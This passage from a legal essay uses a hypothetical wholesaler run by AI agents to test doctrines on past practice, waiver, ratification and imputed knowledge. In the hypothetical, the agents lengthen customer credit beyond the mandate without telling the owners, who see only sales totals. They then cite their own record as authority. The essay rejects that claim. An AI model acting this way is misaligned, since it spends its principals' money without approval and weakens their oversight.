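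On appeal, Chief Justice George Strathy of Ontario set out the rule, which Business Law Today summarizes. A court may admit evidence of later conduct only if it first finds the contract ambiguous, and it must then decide how much weight, if any, to give that evidence. The British Columbia Court of Appeal followed this approach in 2018. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that a judge there considers both the text and the surrounding circumstances before finding an ambiguity.

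The Ontario court excluded later conduct from the "factual matrix", the background that judges use in reading any contract. Mondaq's *What the Ontario Court of Appeal Wants You to Know* explains that such evidence can be self-serving. A party that expects a dispute can act to support its case. If courts treated that conduct as background, it could help create the ambiguity that courts require before admitting it as evidence.

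The Canadian rule would treat the shop's two contracts differently. "Prompt payment" is open to more than one meaning, so a judge could consider the seven months of payments on the thirtieth day. The wholesaler's silence would be more useful evidence than the payments themselves, because paying late suited the shop. "Within 20 days of invoice" leaves much less room for doubt. Unless "invoice" were ambiguous, the shop could not rely on interpretation and would have to argue that the wholesaler had waived the limit or agreed to change it.

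An auditor could apply the same order to an organization's mandate. If the owners had written "no more than 30 days' credit", a record of longer terms would be evidence of a breach, however consistent it was. Because they wrote "ordinary commercial terms", the record is at least admissible as evidence of what that phrase means. But the agents created the record, and longer terms may have helped them report higher sales.

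### What people tolerate while they are still on good terms

Bernstein objects to the American approach on other grounds, arguing in 1996 that what people tolerate during a relationship is a bad guide to what they want a court to enforce. *Merchant law in a merchant court* distinguishes "relationship-preserving norms", which people follow while they hope to go on dealing with each other, from "end-game norms", which they want an outsider to apply once the relationship is breaking down. A seller may let a good customer pay late because the customer's future orders are worth more than the interest. By the time the two are in court, there may be no future orders, and the seller wants the written term it negotiated for that situation.

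In one of Benoliel's examples, contracts for animal feed often require the seller to provide a weight certificate from a federally supervised scale. Official weighing is expensive, so small dealers routinely accept each other's figures. They may still want an arbitrator to insist on the official weight if a deal goes wrong. On this view, the dealers have one intention for ordinary deals and another for disputes, and a court that relies on their daily practice will find only the first.

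Bernstein's evidence came from the National Grain and Feed Association (NGFA), which began arbitrating disputes among its members in 1896. Members must submit their disputes to it, and it can expel those that refuse to pay an award. Its arbitrators know the industry, so the worry that judges will misunderstand the trade does not apply to them. Yet Bernstein found that they did not let trade usage or the parties' conduct vary a written term or an association trade rule. She reasoned that if experts in the business decline to use such evidence, the Code's drafters may have been wrong to think that merchants want it used. The association still runs the system, and its *Arbitration System* lists five sets of trade rules.

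The American contract scholars Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott reached a similar conclusion in 2003. In the passages Benoliel quotes, they argue that friendly behavior shows how the parties want to treat the average case, while courts see the unusual case that the contract was "written to govern".

The same reasoning applies to owners who overlook small departures while business is good. If they notice 34-day payment terms in a year of rising sales and let them pass, that is weak evidence of the limit they would want enforced once customers stopped paying. Bernstein has since extended her criticism of the Code to large companies that act through many people. In an essay whose abstract appears in Legal History Blog's *Bernstein on Merchant Law, the UCC, and the Modern Economy* (2013), she concludes that the effects on "multi-agent firms" call for more than amendments to the Code's rules on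 sales. In such a company, the employee who grants a favor is seldom the one who negotiated the contract.

### Replies to Bernstein

Charny (1996), in *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order*, accepts Bernstein's account of the grain trade but doubts that it supports her conclusion, because the evidence "points equally in both directions". The association's rules are largely a collection of industry practices, and they define even words such as "buy" and "deliver" by what traders do. The members chose which practices to enforce, perhaps for uniformity, or perhaps because the large firms preferred those practices. Their choice does not show that grain traders without an expert tribunal and rulebook of their own would want a court to ignore all their practices.

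Charny also questions the line between a continuing relationship and its end. Unionized workers stay in their jobs while an arbitrator decides a pay dispute, and a worker who wins an unlawful dismissal case goes back to work. Whether a legal fight ends a relationship depends on the customs of the people involved. He suggests distinguishing instead between norms for sharing losses among parties on good terms and norms for punishing someone who has broken the rules deliberately or badly. He also worries about small traders without lawyers, whom the Code protects if they rely on an informal understanding because they do not know that the written form contradicts it.

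Johnston (2001), in *Should the Law Ignore Commercial Norms?*, responds to Bernstein's later research on the cotton trade, in which she found that arbitrators on one cotton appeals board mentioned custom in only four of 42 opinions between 1929 and 1951. Johnston points out that nobody had counted how often judges mention custom in comparable cases under the Code, so readers cannot tell whether four in 42 is low. Cotton traders settle most of their disputes informally, but so do most other businesses, including those that rely on the ordinary courts.

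A further reply draws on *Commercial norms, commercial codes, and international commercial arbitration*, in which Drahozal studied tribunals that compete for business from companies around the world. Their arbitrators are often experienced generalists, so they resemble judges more than grain merchants do. The rules of the International Chamber of Commerce direct its tribunals to take account of the contract and the relevant trade usages, and other leading institutions have similar rules. Drahozal concludes that companies find trade usage worth its costs.

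But he found less support for using the parties' own history. The institutions' rules do not give prior dealings a role comparable to that of trade usage, and arbitrators rely on them much less in their awards. His study therefore counters Bernstein's argument about trade usage but leaves her argument about the parties' own conduct largely unchallenged. An organization that offers its own past decisions as the standard is relying on the kind of evidence that these tribunals use less.

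### Whether leniency survives if it counts as a concession

A party that expects a court to treat its patience as a concession has a reason to be less patient. Ben-Shahar developed this argument in *The Tentative Case Against Flexibility in Commercial Law* (1999), and scholars call this a "rigidity effect". Benoliel illustrates it with an example from the law professor Robert Hillman. A gardener has agreed to mow a lawn every Saturday but would sometimes prefer Sunday, which wouldn't harm the owner. If the owner can lose the right to Saturday mowing by accepting a few Sundays, a cautious owner will insist on Saturday every time.

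In *Rights Eroding by Past Breach*, a working paper from the same year, Ben-Shahar used a simple model to ask how much a party loses when the law lets its rights erode. A seller owes a buyer 100 units of goods in each period, and the buyer has paid in advance. A lawsuit costs each side 30. Courts make no mistakes, and a buyer who sues can recover only the current period's shortfall.

With a single delivery, an opportunistic seller sends 70 of the 100 owed. The buyer could sue for the missing 30, but suing would cost 30. If there are two deliveries and the buyer's rights are fixed, the seller does this both times, and the buyer receives 140 of the 200 owed.

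Now suppose that whatever the buyer accepts without suing becomes the seller's duty in the next period. The solution starts from the end. If the buyer accepted an amount *v* in period 1, the seller owes *v* in period 2 and will send *v* − 30, again keeping the cost of a lawsuit. Accepting *v* therefore gives the buyer *v* + (*v* − 30) in total. If the buyer sues in period 1 instead, it gets 100 less the cost of 30. The duty also stays at 100, so it gets another 70 in period 2, for a total of 140. The seller sends the smallest *v* that makes a suit not worth bringing:

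*v* + (*v* − 30) = 140, so *v* = 85.

The seller sends 85 and then 55. Under a milder rule, the duty in period 2 is the average of the contract's 100 and the amount the buyer accepted in period 1. By the same method, the seller then sends 80 and 60.

| Rule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights are fixed | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Rights erode halfway to the last accepted delivery | 80 | 60 | 140 |
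| Rights erode fully to the last accepted delivery | 85 | 55 | 140 |

The seller delivers the same total under every rule, and the cost of suing determines the buyer's total loss. Erosion makes the buyer stricter at first, because for each unit it concedes now, it will lose another later. The seller knows this and cheats less in period 1, but in period 2 the buyer again loses whatever it conceded. With three deliveries and full erosion, the seller delivers 90, 75 and 45 units. These total 210, the same as three deliveries of 70 without erosion.

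In the model, eroding a right need not hurt the party that holds it. The result also supports part of the rigidity argument, since the buyer becomes less tolerant early on. But the model leaves out the kind of leniency the gardener wants. Ben-Shahar assumes that a breach never makes the two parties better off overall, whereas moving the mowing to Sunday helps one without hurting the other. If the fear of losing a right prevents many such adjustments, the parties lose value that does not appear in the table.

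Defenders of the doctrine reply that it makes adjustment easier, because the parties do not have to redraft the contract whenever they change a routine. It also protects a party that reasonably relied on the new routine, and it supplies terms for recurring events that nobody thought of at signing. The right to withdraw a waiver also addresses some of the concern about rigidity. The lawn's owner can allow Sundays in July and ask for Saturdays again from August. Bernstein answers that even a small risk of being held to a favor will discourage people from granting it. No study that Benoliel discusses measures how often this happens.

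Ben-Shahar presents the equal totals as a benchmark and expects them to differ in practice when a rule changes the cost of enforcing a right or the information its holder needs. Information matters most for the wholesaler's owners. The buyer in the model sees exactly how much arrives in each period and can threaten to sue over any shortfall. The owners see only sales totals, so nothing prompts them to object while the payment period is still close to 30 days. If their rights eroded anyway, they would bear the later loss without the early strictness that offsets it in the model.

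In several areas of law that Ben-Shahar surveys, the holder of a right can protect it with little effort. A patent owner who objects to an infringement, even without going to court, can keep the infringer from relying on the owner's inaction. Under adverse possession, a person who openly occupies someone else's land for long enough, 20 years in most states, can become its owner. But if the landowner gives permission, the period stops running because the occupation is no longer hostile. Owners who want their agents to be flexible could similarly record that they allow longer payment terms for one season and that the usual limit still stands.

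Public law offers a stricter model. American courts reject desuetude, the doctrine in many countries that a statute can lose its force if officials ignore it for long enough. A court of appeals held that the authorities in the District of Columbia had in effect repealed a law by not enforcing it for 78 years, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1953. If owners' instructions work like a statute in this respect, a limit stays in place however long the agents ignore it and the owners fail to enforce it.

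## Whether an organization can create the practice it is judged by

Suppose the owners learn at the end of the sixth year that customers have 54 days to pay, and they ask the agents to justify it. The agents have no instruction on payment terms, but they have a complete record of every sale, and they argue that it shows what "ordinary commercial terms" means at this wholesaler.

### The argument for self-made precedents

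The agents' case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Repeated conduct shows how those doing the work understood the mandate.
2. Consistent conduct lets other people plan.
3. A record from the time is better evidence than later recollection.
4. So where the mandate leaves a gap, the record should fill it.

Labor arbitrators have examined arguments like this more thoroughly than anyone else. Unionized American employers and their unions usually agree to send disputes about their collective agreement to an arbitrator, who often has to decide whether a long-standing workplace practice is binding. In *Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements*, a 1961 paper for fellow arbitrators, Mittenthal gives a good reason for taking practice seriously: an arbitrator who follows the parties' own history applies their values instead of an outsider's, so they are more likely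 to accept the result.

### How far the premises go

Conduct can show how agents read a mandate. A year of sales at 30 days suggests that the wholesaler's agents took "ordinary commercial terms" to mean about 30 days. In a reply printed with Mittenthal's paper, the lawyer Alex Elson compared past practice to a government agency's day-to-day reading of the statute it administers, which courts then treated with great respect. American courts defer to agencies less than they did in 1961. In any case, the comparison supports only the agents' early reading, because by the sixth year they were reading the same mandate differently.

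Conduct may also reflect no reading at all. Mittenthal separates a practice from its results with the example of a plant that has two crews of electricians. Overtime always goes to the crew already working on the job, and over the years the crews happen to get about the same amount. Equal overtime is not the practice, because nobody was trying to equalize it. The wholesaler's 54 days may have a similar origin. If the agents granted small extensions whenever customers asked, none of them decided that 54 days was ordinary.

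Consistency does help people plan, and arbitrators protect those who have relied on it. In another of Mittenthal's examples, an employer has always overlooked lateness of less than five minutes. When such lateness becomes widespread, the employer disciplines a few workers without warning. Mittenthal doubts that it has "just cause", the usual contractual condition for discipline, because the workers had good reason to think a few minutes didn't matter. The employer can end the practice by announcing that it will no longer ignore lateness, and can then discipline people for it.

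The wholesaler's record is also less consistent than it looks, because it shows a steady 30 days for one year and then a different figure every month. Only the growth rate is constant in the later years. If that growth were the practice, customers would have 99 days to pay by the end of year 11, and nobody who read "ordinary commercial terms" could have planned on that.

The agents' strongest premise is that records should be preferred to memory. Harry Shulman, the permanent arbitrator between Ford Motor Company and the United Automobile Workers, found that union witnesses remembered only the occasions that helped their case and supervisors remembered only the others. In a passage Mittenthal quotes, Shulman called the usual result "a bog of contradictions, fragments, doubts, and one-sided views". Written records can settle such disputes, but Mittenthal found that employers seldom kept them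 for long and that sorting through them could be expensive. Software agents that log every decision largely remove those difficulties.

A complete sales log still shows only what the agents did, not what the owners intended. John Hogan, an economist who also replied to Mittenthal, stressed the value of a record of the negotiations, which can show whether the parties discussed a point, left it out on purpose or forgot it. For the wholesaler, the equivalent would be a note of what the owners had in mind when they chose the words "ordinary commercial terms".

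The agents' conclusion therefore needs another premise, that the owners shared the agents' reading of the mandate. Nothing in the log supports it.

### Why one side's habit is not enough

Commercial law does not supply the missing premise either. The text that the New York State Senate publishes defines both course of performance and course of dealing as conduct "between the parties". If one party's habits alone could determine what an agreement meant, that party could change the agreement by acting as it liked.

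Under the Restatement comment in Open Casebook, such habits count only against the party responsible for them. They can show, for example, that this party knew what the other side meant. The agents gave 30 days when the mandate was new. If the owners had 30 days in mind, the first year's sales suggest the agents knew it, which makes the later terms harder to excuse.

### Shulman's award at Ford

Shulman distinguished shared practices from one-sided ones in an award of September 4, 1952. The agreement between Ford and the union did not require existing practices to continue, so he had to decide which, if any, bound the company.

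Shulman reasoned that some practices rest on joint agreement. Neither side can change such a practice alone because both agreed to it, not because it is old. Other practices are "mere happenstance", or methods that management found convenient and was free to choose. Shulman called these "merely present ways, not prescribed ways, of doing things". Management can change them as freely as it adopted them, unless the contract says otherwise.

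His reason was that employers and unions put great effort into negotiating the details of an agreement. If every settled habit had the same force as a written term, they would also be unknowingly committing themselves to unstated terms that might matter more than the written ones.

Many arbitrators went further than Shulman. Mittenthal reports that most were willing to treat an established practice as part of the agreement if nobody had challenged it during negotiations. On that basis they stopped employers from withdrawing paid lunch periods, free milk and cheap home electricity. They argued that nobody can write down all the rules of an industrial plant, so negotiators must take existing practices for granted. Mittenthal pointed out that this reasoning presumes silence at the bargaining table is consent, whether or not the negotiators ever thought about the practice. He preferred to ask,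 as Shulman did, whether the two sides had in fact agreed.

Even the majority's approach would not help the wholesaler's agents. In the milk and lunch cases, the arbitrator held an employer to its own conduct for the other side's benefit, whereas the agents want to use their own conduct to bind the owners.

### Mittenthal's tests

Mittenthal defines a practice as a way of doing things that the people at a plant have understood and accepted for a long time. He lists the qualities a course of conduct needs before an arbitrator should call it a practice. He adds mutuality, which affects how much force an established practice has. The table applies his tests to the wholesaler.

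| Test | What it requires | 30 days in year 1 | Longer terms in years 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and consistency | The same response whenever the same conditions arise | Met | Doubtful, since the period changes every month |
| Repetition | More than one or two isolated instances | Met | Met |
| Longevity | Enough time for a pattern to emerge, with no fixed minimum | Arguable | Met |
| Acceptance | Both sides know of the conduct and regard it as the correct way | Not met | Not met |
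| Mutuality | A joint understanding, and not just one side's choice | Not met | Not met |

The agents do well on clarity, consistency and persistence, which an organization can achieve by itself. But acceptance and mutuality depend on the owners, who saw only sales totals.

Mutuality is the hardest of these to establish, because most practices develop without any discussion. Mittenthal (1994), in *The Ever-Present Past*, explains that arbitrators will infer it from long acquiescence, but more readily on some subjects than others. He expects them to find it in a longstanding paid lunch period, but not in a day shift that has always started at 8:00 a.m. He expects them to disagree about a yearly gift of a Thanksgiving turkey.

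The same paper contains the best reply to the objection. Mittenthal did not think a party had to prove mutuality when it used a practice only to clarify ambiguous words or give content to general ones. "Ordinary commercial terms" is a very general phrase, so the agents could say that they are only giving it content. But Mittenthal's definition of a practice includes acceptance, so even if the agents need not prove a joint understanding, they still have to show that both sides knew about the conduct and thought it proper. The wholesaler's owners had never seen the payment terms, so they could not have thought them proper.

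Mittenthal also admitted that his first paper had overlooked the question of who must know about a practice. The people who administer the agreement probably know every practice in a plant of 50 workers, but they will be unaware of many in a plant of 5,000. He concluded that agreement must extend as far as the practice does, so a department's officials cannot bind the whole plant. Elson had raised the point in 1961, when he observed that arbitrators often relied on the conduct of foremen and shop stewards who might never have sat at the bargaining table. A coordinating agent's approval of another agent's terms has the same defect, because it adds a second opinion from inside the organization without informing the owners.

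### When practice conflicts with clear words

The wholesaler's mandate is vague, so its case is easier than one in which practice contradicts an instruction. Benjamin Aaron, another arbitrator, considered the harder case in 1955, using an invented contract under which seniority governed "in the following situations only": promotions, downgrading, layoffs and transfers. For five years the employer had also used seniority to assign overtime, and then it stopped. Aaron thought the practice should prevail if the negotiators had never considered overtime, since an inexperienced draftsman might have written "only".

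Mittenthal largely agreed, provided that the practice was strong enough to prove that both sides had agreed to change the contract. Hogan was less willing to agree, because he thought that leaving a right unenforced does not normally end the right or the power to enforce it. An employer may leave a right unenforced to preserve good relations, and a union may do so because grievances cost money.

Arbitrators have since moved closer to Hogan. By 1994, Mittenthal found that clear contract language would ordinarily override a conflicting practice, even one both sides had accepted. Employers had also tried to keep practice out of their agreements. One auto parts maker's contract declared all past practices "null and void" unless the agreement spelled them out. Owners who distrust their organization's habits could put a similar sentence in the mandate. Mittenthal's papers remain standard reading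 on the subject, and the Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Past Practice* presents them as its two sources.

In the American steel industry, the parties chose the opposite rule. Their agreements expressly preserved "local working conditions", the established practices of each plant. Mittenthal describes a machine that five workers have always run. The employer may cut the crew if new technology reduces the work, but not merely because it has discovered that its original estimate was wrong and four workers were always enough. The early mistake becomes the standard because the employer signed a clause that gave its practices this effect, whereas the wholesaler's owners signed no such clause.

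### When the party that acted alone cites its own record

In most of these disputes, workers wanted to hold an employer to a practice. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles unfair labor practice cases, has considered a situation closer to that of the wholesaler's agents, in which an employer changed working conditions without consulting anyone and then cited those changes as a practice that entitled it to make further changes.

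The Board rejected this defense in two decisions of August 2023, *Wendt* and *Tecnocap*. The NLRB's *Board Revises Standard on Employers’ Duty to Bargain Before Changing Terms* (2023) explains that an employer cannot justify new changes by pointing to those it made alone before its workers had a union. It had no duty to bargain then, so the union had not accepted its freedom to act. Once an agreement has expired, the employer also cannot rely on changes it made under that agreement's management-rights clause, which let it decide certain matters alone. Fisher Phillips' *Labor Board Limits Employer Actions During First Contract Negotiations* quotes the Board as denying that such a clause becomes a privilege to act alone "effectively in perpetuity".

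One of the Board's reasons applies well beyond labor law. If a temporary grant of discretion could become permanent, unions would be reluctant to agree to management-rights clauses. Owners would be cautious for the same reason. Suppose the wholesaler's first mandate had let the agents set whatever terms they liked for a year, and the owners then replaced it with "ordinary commercial terms". If the agents could claim the first year's discretion as a continuing right, sensible owners would never have granted it.

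The analogy is imperfect because these decisions enforce a statutory duty to bargain, and owners have no such duty toward their agents, so the agents' position is weaker than the employer's. The decisions also may not last. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the Board's new Republican majority has reversed a precedent for the first time, although that precedent concerned workplace discipline.

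### Applying the doctrines to the wholesaler

The UCC does not govern the relation between the owners and their wholesaler, because it does not cover an owner's instructions to an organization. Agency law does, along with company law if the wholesaler is a company. The Code's categories are useful here only because they sort records by what each side knew and when.

| The owners' position | Closest doctrine | What the record can show |
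|---|---|---|
| The mandate runs on, and the owners see the payment terms in monthly reports without objecting | Course of performance | How both sides understand the mandate now in force |
| The owners see last year's terms and then renew the mandate in the same words | Course of dealing | What both sides understood the renewed words to mean |
| The owners see only sales totals | Neither | How the agents acted |

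Renewal gives owners a regular occasion to think about what their words have come to mean. According to Mittenthal, if an employer and a union reuse an ambiguous clause after practice has given it a meaning, arbitrators presume that it keeps that meaning. To change it, the two must rewrite the clause; one side's objection during negotiations is not enough. Owners have more freedom because they can correct the meaning with a single instruction.

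An informed renewal by owners may be better evidence of acceptance than one by a union. Elson pointed out that a union might dislike a practice but leave it alone, because it might have to concede something else to get a change. The owners don't have to give the agents anything in return for shorter payment terms. If they know about the longer terms and renew the mandate unchanged, they probably don't mind those terms much.

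Even then, the renewal covers only what the owners saw. Under Mittenthal's rule, a practice is no broader than the circumstances that produced it, so a way of assigning work on the night shift does not automatically extend to the day shift. If the owners renewed the mandate at the end of year five, with a report of 48-day terms in front of them, they accepted 48 days but not a further 1% every month.

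The wholesaler as described belongs in the last row of the table, and its record doesn't fill the gap in the mandate. Contract law can fill such gaps without relying on practice. Under section 204 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reproduces, a court supplies a reasonable term when the parties have not agreed on an essential one. An auditor could likewise ask what credit period is reasonable for this wholesaler, without assuming the agents' figure is reasonable.

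### Three uses of a record

An organization can offer its past conduct as evidence of what its principals wanted, as a test of whether it treats like cases alike, or as authority to continue as before. The objection to one-sided conduct affects some of these uses more than others.

A record that only the agents knew about is weak evidence of the principals' wishes, though not worthless. In the first year the agents had no earlier decisions to defend, and their choice of 30 days may have been a sensible reading of the phrase. The later terms departed from that reading and deserve less weight. This assessment could change considerably depending on what the owners knew, which the log cannot show.

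The objection does not apply to using a record to test consistency, because an organization can be asked to explain its own decisions whether or not its principals approved them. If two similar shops place the same order in the same week and one gets 30 days while the other gets 54, an auditor can reasonably ask why, and there may be a good answer. Mittenthal quotes Aaron's advice to look for the cause of an apparent inconsistency, and gives the example of a plant that had suspended long-serving workers for two to five weeks for fighting. The plant then dismissed an employee who was new and had started a fight without provocation, and those differences could explain the harsher penalty.

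A consistency test is limited because the wholesaler would pass it easily: it gives every customer who buys in a given month the same terms and barely changes them from month to month. Contract law also imposes no general duty of consistency. According to the Restatement comments in Open Casebook, the law does not penalize parties for failing to follow their own earlier usage. An organization's principals should want it to change a bad practice, even though it will look inconsistent for a while.

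The record cannot be a source of authority. If the mandate gave the agents discretion over credit, they had it before the first sale, and six years of using it added nothing. If the mandate did not give them discretion, they could not create it by using it anyway. Otherwise each unauthorized sale would help authorize the next, and the agents who exceeded their instructions most often would have the widest powers. The owners could approve the longer terms once they learned of them, but the authority would then come from that approval.

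### Customers who relied on the practice

Customers are in a different position because they and the wholesaler are the two sides of a sale, so the Code applies directly. For example, a shop may have a long-running supply agreement that promises "usual credit terms". Every bill states a due date, the shop pays by that date, and the wholesaler accepts the money. Both sides know what is happening, so this can be a true course of performance, and the shop can use it to show what "usual credit terms" means.

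The owners' ignorance would probably not defeat the shop's claim. The shop dealt with the wholesaler, and a business is generally bound by what its agents appear to outsiders to have authority to do. Setting credit terms is a normal part of selling. The shop's claim depends on what it could reasonably believe about the wholesaler, and it had no way of knowing the terms of the owners' mandate. The same sales can therefore bind the wholesaler to the shop without proving anything about what the owners wanted.

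This leaves the owners with a cost they never approved. A shop that buys $10,000 of goods a month on 54-day terms owes the wholesaler about $8,000 more at any time than it would on 30-day terms. With 100 such shops, the wholesaler has lent about $800,000 extra. The agents could not give themselves the authority to make those loans, but they made them anyway, and the customers have arranged their finances around the money.

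The owners can order the agents to stop lengthening the terms today, but getting the $800,000 back will take longer. If a supply agreement fixes the longer period for a set time, the owners may have to wait until it ends.

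## What principals must know before their silence counts

The wholesaler's owners saw only sales totals, so their silence did not mean they accepted the longer payment terms. The case would be harder to judge if they had seen a little more, such as one line in a long log or a summary that another AI agent had checked for them. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has detailed rules on how much a principal must know before failing to object has legal effect.

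The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains many of these rules. They apply to agents that are legal persons, which software is not, so they cover the wholesaler's agents only by analogy. Agency law is a closer analogy than sales law because it deals with someone who acts for another under instructions.

### How silence can authorize the next act

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wishes it to act that way, so an agent cannot create authority by finding a justification afterward. The belief must rest on the principal's "manifestations", meaning words or conduct that express the principal's wishes.

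A principal does not have to spell out every step. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* illustrates section 2.02 with a brake repair. A customer who asks for working brakes does not have to approve the size of the wrench, but the request does not authorize the mechanic to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

Past silence can also show what a principal wishes. Under a comment to section 2.02 of the Restatement, a court deciding whether an agent reasonably interpreted its principal's wishes can consider whether the principal knew about earlier acts of the same kind and did not object. *Ratification*, a paper by Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, includes the comment. In *Panamerican Operating, Inc., a Texas Corporation v. Maud Smith Estate*, a Texas appeals court quotes the Restatement's test, under which silence can count as assent if a reasonable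 person who disagreed would have spoken up, given what others would conclude from the silence.

Suppose that at the end of the second year the owners read a report that customers now have 34 days to pay, up from 30. They could object with a one-line message, but they do not. When the agents offer 34 days the next month, they can reasonably believe that the owners are content with it, and the owners' conduct gives them the authority to do so. If the agents had sent no report, the same sales would have given them no evidence of the owners' wishes.

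The authority extends only to similar acts, so silence about 34 days does not authorize 54. But if the owners receive the current figure every month, each figure is only a few hours longer than the last one they accepted. The agents might then reach 54 days with authority at every step, because owners who watch a slow change and let it continue may well have consented to it.

The agents' duty of loyalty limits this argument. Under section 2.02, an agent's reading of its instructions is judged in light of that duty, so agents that plan to lengthen terms indefinitely should not rely on each increase being too small to notice. A loyal agent would report the total change and the plan. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. If several large customers went bankrupt owing the wholesaler money, the agents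 could no longer rely on the owners' silence in a better year.

### Approving an act afterward

A principal's acquiescence in earlier acts can authorize later ones, while ratification applies to an act already done without authority. Section 4.01, as the American Law Institute quotes it in a case report, defines ratification as the "affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives that act the same effect as if it had been authorized.

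Because ratification applies retroactively, the principal has to know what it is approving. DeMott explains that the principal must have all the material facts and that its consent must identify the conduct it covers. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of the relevant events. For the wholesaler, the material facts would include how long the credit lasts, how many customers receive it and how much they owe.

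In a Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that by keeping this money the client had ratified the settlement. The court refused to decide the point without further investigation, because nothing the client had signed indicated that taking money from the fund would mean approving the settlement.

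Under Section 4.06, missing facts protect a principal only if it did not know it lacked them. A principal that knows its information is incomplete and approves anyway takes the risk. In a related case about unlawful text messages, described in the American Law Institute's report, one company escaped liability because it did not know of the violation or of any facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. The Ninth Circuit later took a broader view of ratification. Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification* (2019) reports its split decision that a jury could hold a company owning billions of dollars in student debt liable for violations by outside debt collectors.

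DeMott starts from the rule that a principal that learns of an unauthorized act and says nothing has not consented, even if it knows everything. But a court may infer consent if past dealings would lead the other side to treat silence as approval, or if the principal keeps the benefit of the act. In Belgium, a long silence counts as implied ratification, while South African courts find ratification only if no other reading of the principal's conduct is reasonable. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* notes that an employer may ratify an employee's assault by failing to investigate or respond to complaints.

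The wholesaler's owners kept the profits from sales on 54-day terms. But DeMott notes that a principal may not know the details of what its agent did, or may have a separate claim to the benefit. Both points help the owners, who did not know the terms and already owned the goods.

### Why the agents cannot lend the owners their knowledge

The agents could also argue that they knew about the longer terms, that the law treats a principal as knowing what its agents know, and that the owners therefore "knew" and failed to object.

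Section 5.03 of the Restatement attributes to a principal the facts that an agent knows or has reason to know, if they matter to the agent's duties. Lawyers call this imputation. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) illustrates it with Isabella, an art collector whose agent, Bernard, sells one of her paintings as a Vermeer although he knows it is a forgery. Isabella believes it is genuine, but the buyer can still sue her for fraud because the law treats Bernard's knowledge as hers.

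Imputation protects outsiders. Without it, Isabella could keep the buyer's money if nobody discovered the forgery and blame Bernard if somebody did. She could also reward him for sales and let him understand that she would rather not hear bad news. The buyer could seldom prove such an understanding, so the rule doesn't require the buyer to prove it. Imputation also gives principals a reason to choose and supervise their agents carefully.

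None of these reasons helps an agent against its own principal. DeMott states that an agent cannot use imputation to defeat the principal's claims against it. The agent normally has a duty to pass on important information. If the agent's private knowledge counted as the principal's in a dispute between them, withholding information would have the same effect as reporting it.

Under section 5.04, an agent's knowledge does not count as the principal's if the agent has turned wholly against the principal, unless disregarding that knowledge would harm an outsider who dealt with the agent in good faith, or the principal knowingly keeps the benefit. This exception for disloyal agents is narrow and does not cover mixed motives. For fear of losing his commission, Bernard may hide a defect in a property that Isabella is buying, but he is still carrying out her purchase, so his knowledge counts as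 hers. If the seller bribes him to hide the defect, Isabella is generally not treated as knowing about it.

The wholesaler's agents were probably trying to increase sales, so section 5.04 would not help the owners much against a customer. If a shop told the agents that it gave its own customers 54 days because the wholesaler gave it 54, the law could treat the owners as knowing this. But the owners do not need section 5.04 in a dispute with their agents, because section 5.03 concerns a principal's legal relations with third parties.

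Principals can also be bound to outsiders by terms they have never seen. The American Law Institute summarizes a case in which the Eleventh Circuit held that terms printed on packages of roofing shingles applied to homeowners whose roofers had ordered the shingles and opened the packages. The decision settled whether the terms applied between the homeowners and the manufacturer. In a dispute between the homeowners and their roofers, it would not have been evidence that the homeowners had read the packages.

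### What Congress knew

Two US Supreme Court decisions reached opposite results on whether Congress had consented to an official practice by leaving it alone. In both cases, officials had followed the practice for decades and then cited their own record.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Midwest Oil Co* (1915) concerned federal oil land. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *United States v. Midwest Oil Company*, explain that an 1897 law made such land "free and open to occupation, exploration and purchase" by citizens, which led to a land rush. In 1909 the head of the Geological Survey reported that California's oil land would soon all pass out of government hands. President Taft closed large areas to new claims that September, although he was unsure he could do so lawfully. The government later sued over land that prospectors had claimed after his order.

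The Court upheld Taft's order. Presidents had withdrawn public land without specific permission since early in the country's history, and Congress had known about the practice and never repudiated it. The Court said this long acceptance raised a presumption that Congress had consented, although a president cannot "by his course of action, create a power". It compared Congress to a landowner, who may give powers to an agent by implication as well as expressly. It did not decide whether Taft could have closed the land without that practice.

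The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978) reached the opposite result. A statute let the Commission, which regulates American securities markets, suspend trading in a stock without a hearing "for a period not exceeding ten days". The Commission used consecutive ten-day orders to stop trading in Canadian Javelin, a mining company, for over a year, and then did so again with a second series of 37 orders. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, challenged the second series.

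The Commission replied that it had read the statute this way since 1944 and that Congress knew this. In 1963 it had described the practice in one paragraph of a 30-page report to a House subcommittee. A Senate committee had written that it "accepts this interpretation", and Congress had then reenacted the power. The Court would not presume from "a few isolated statements in the thousands of pages of legislative documents" that Congress as a whole knew about the practice. It added that even general awareness might not have changed the statute's plain meaning. It also repeated its warning that an agency may not "bootstrap itself" into power by repeatedly violating its mandate.

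The two decisions agree that officials cannot create authority through repetition alone. They differ mainly in what Congress had written and what it knew.

| | *Midwest Oil* | *Sloan* | The wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Oil land open to claims, with no stated limit on withdrawals | Suspensions of no more than ten days | "Ordinary commercial terms" |
| What the principal knew | Congress had long known of the practice | One committee accepted it, with little sign of wider awareness | The owners saw only sales totals |
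| Effect of the practice | Kept land available for Congress to decide about later | Stopped trading for over a year without a hearing | Lent the owners' money to customers |

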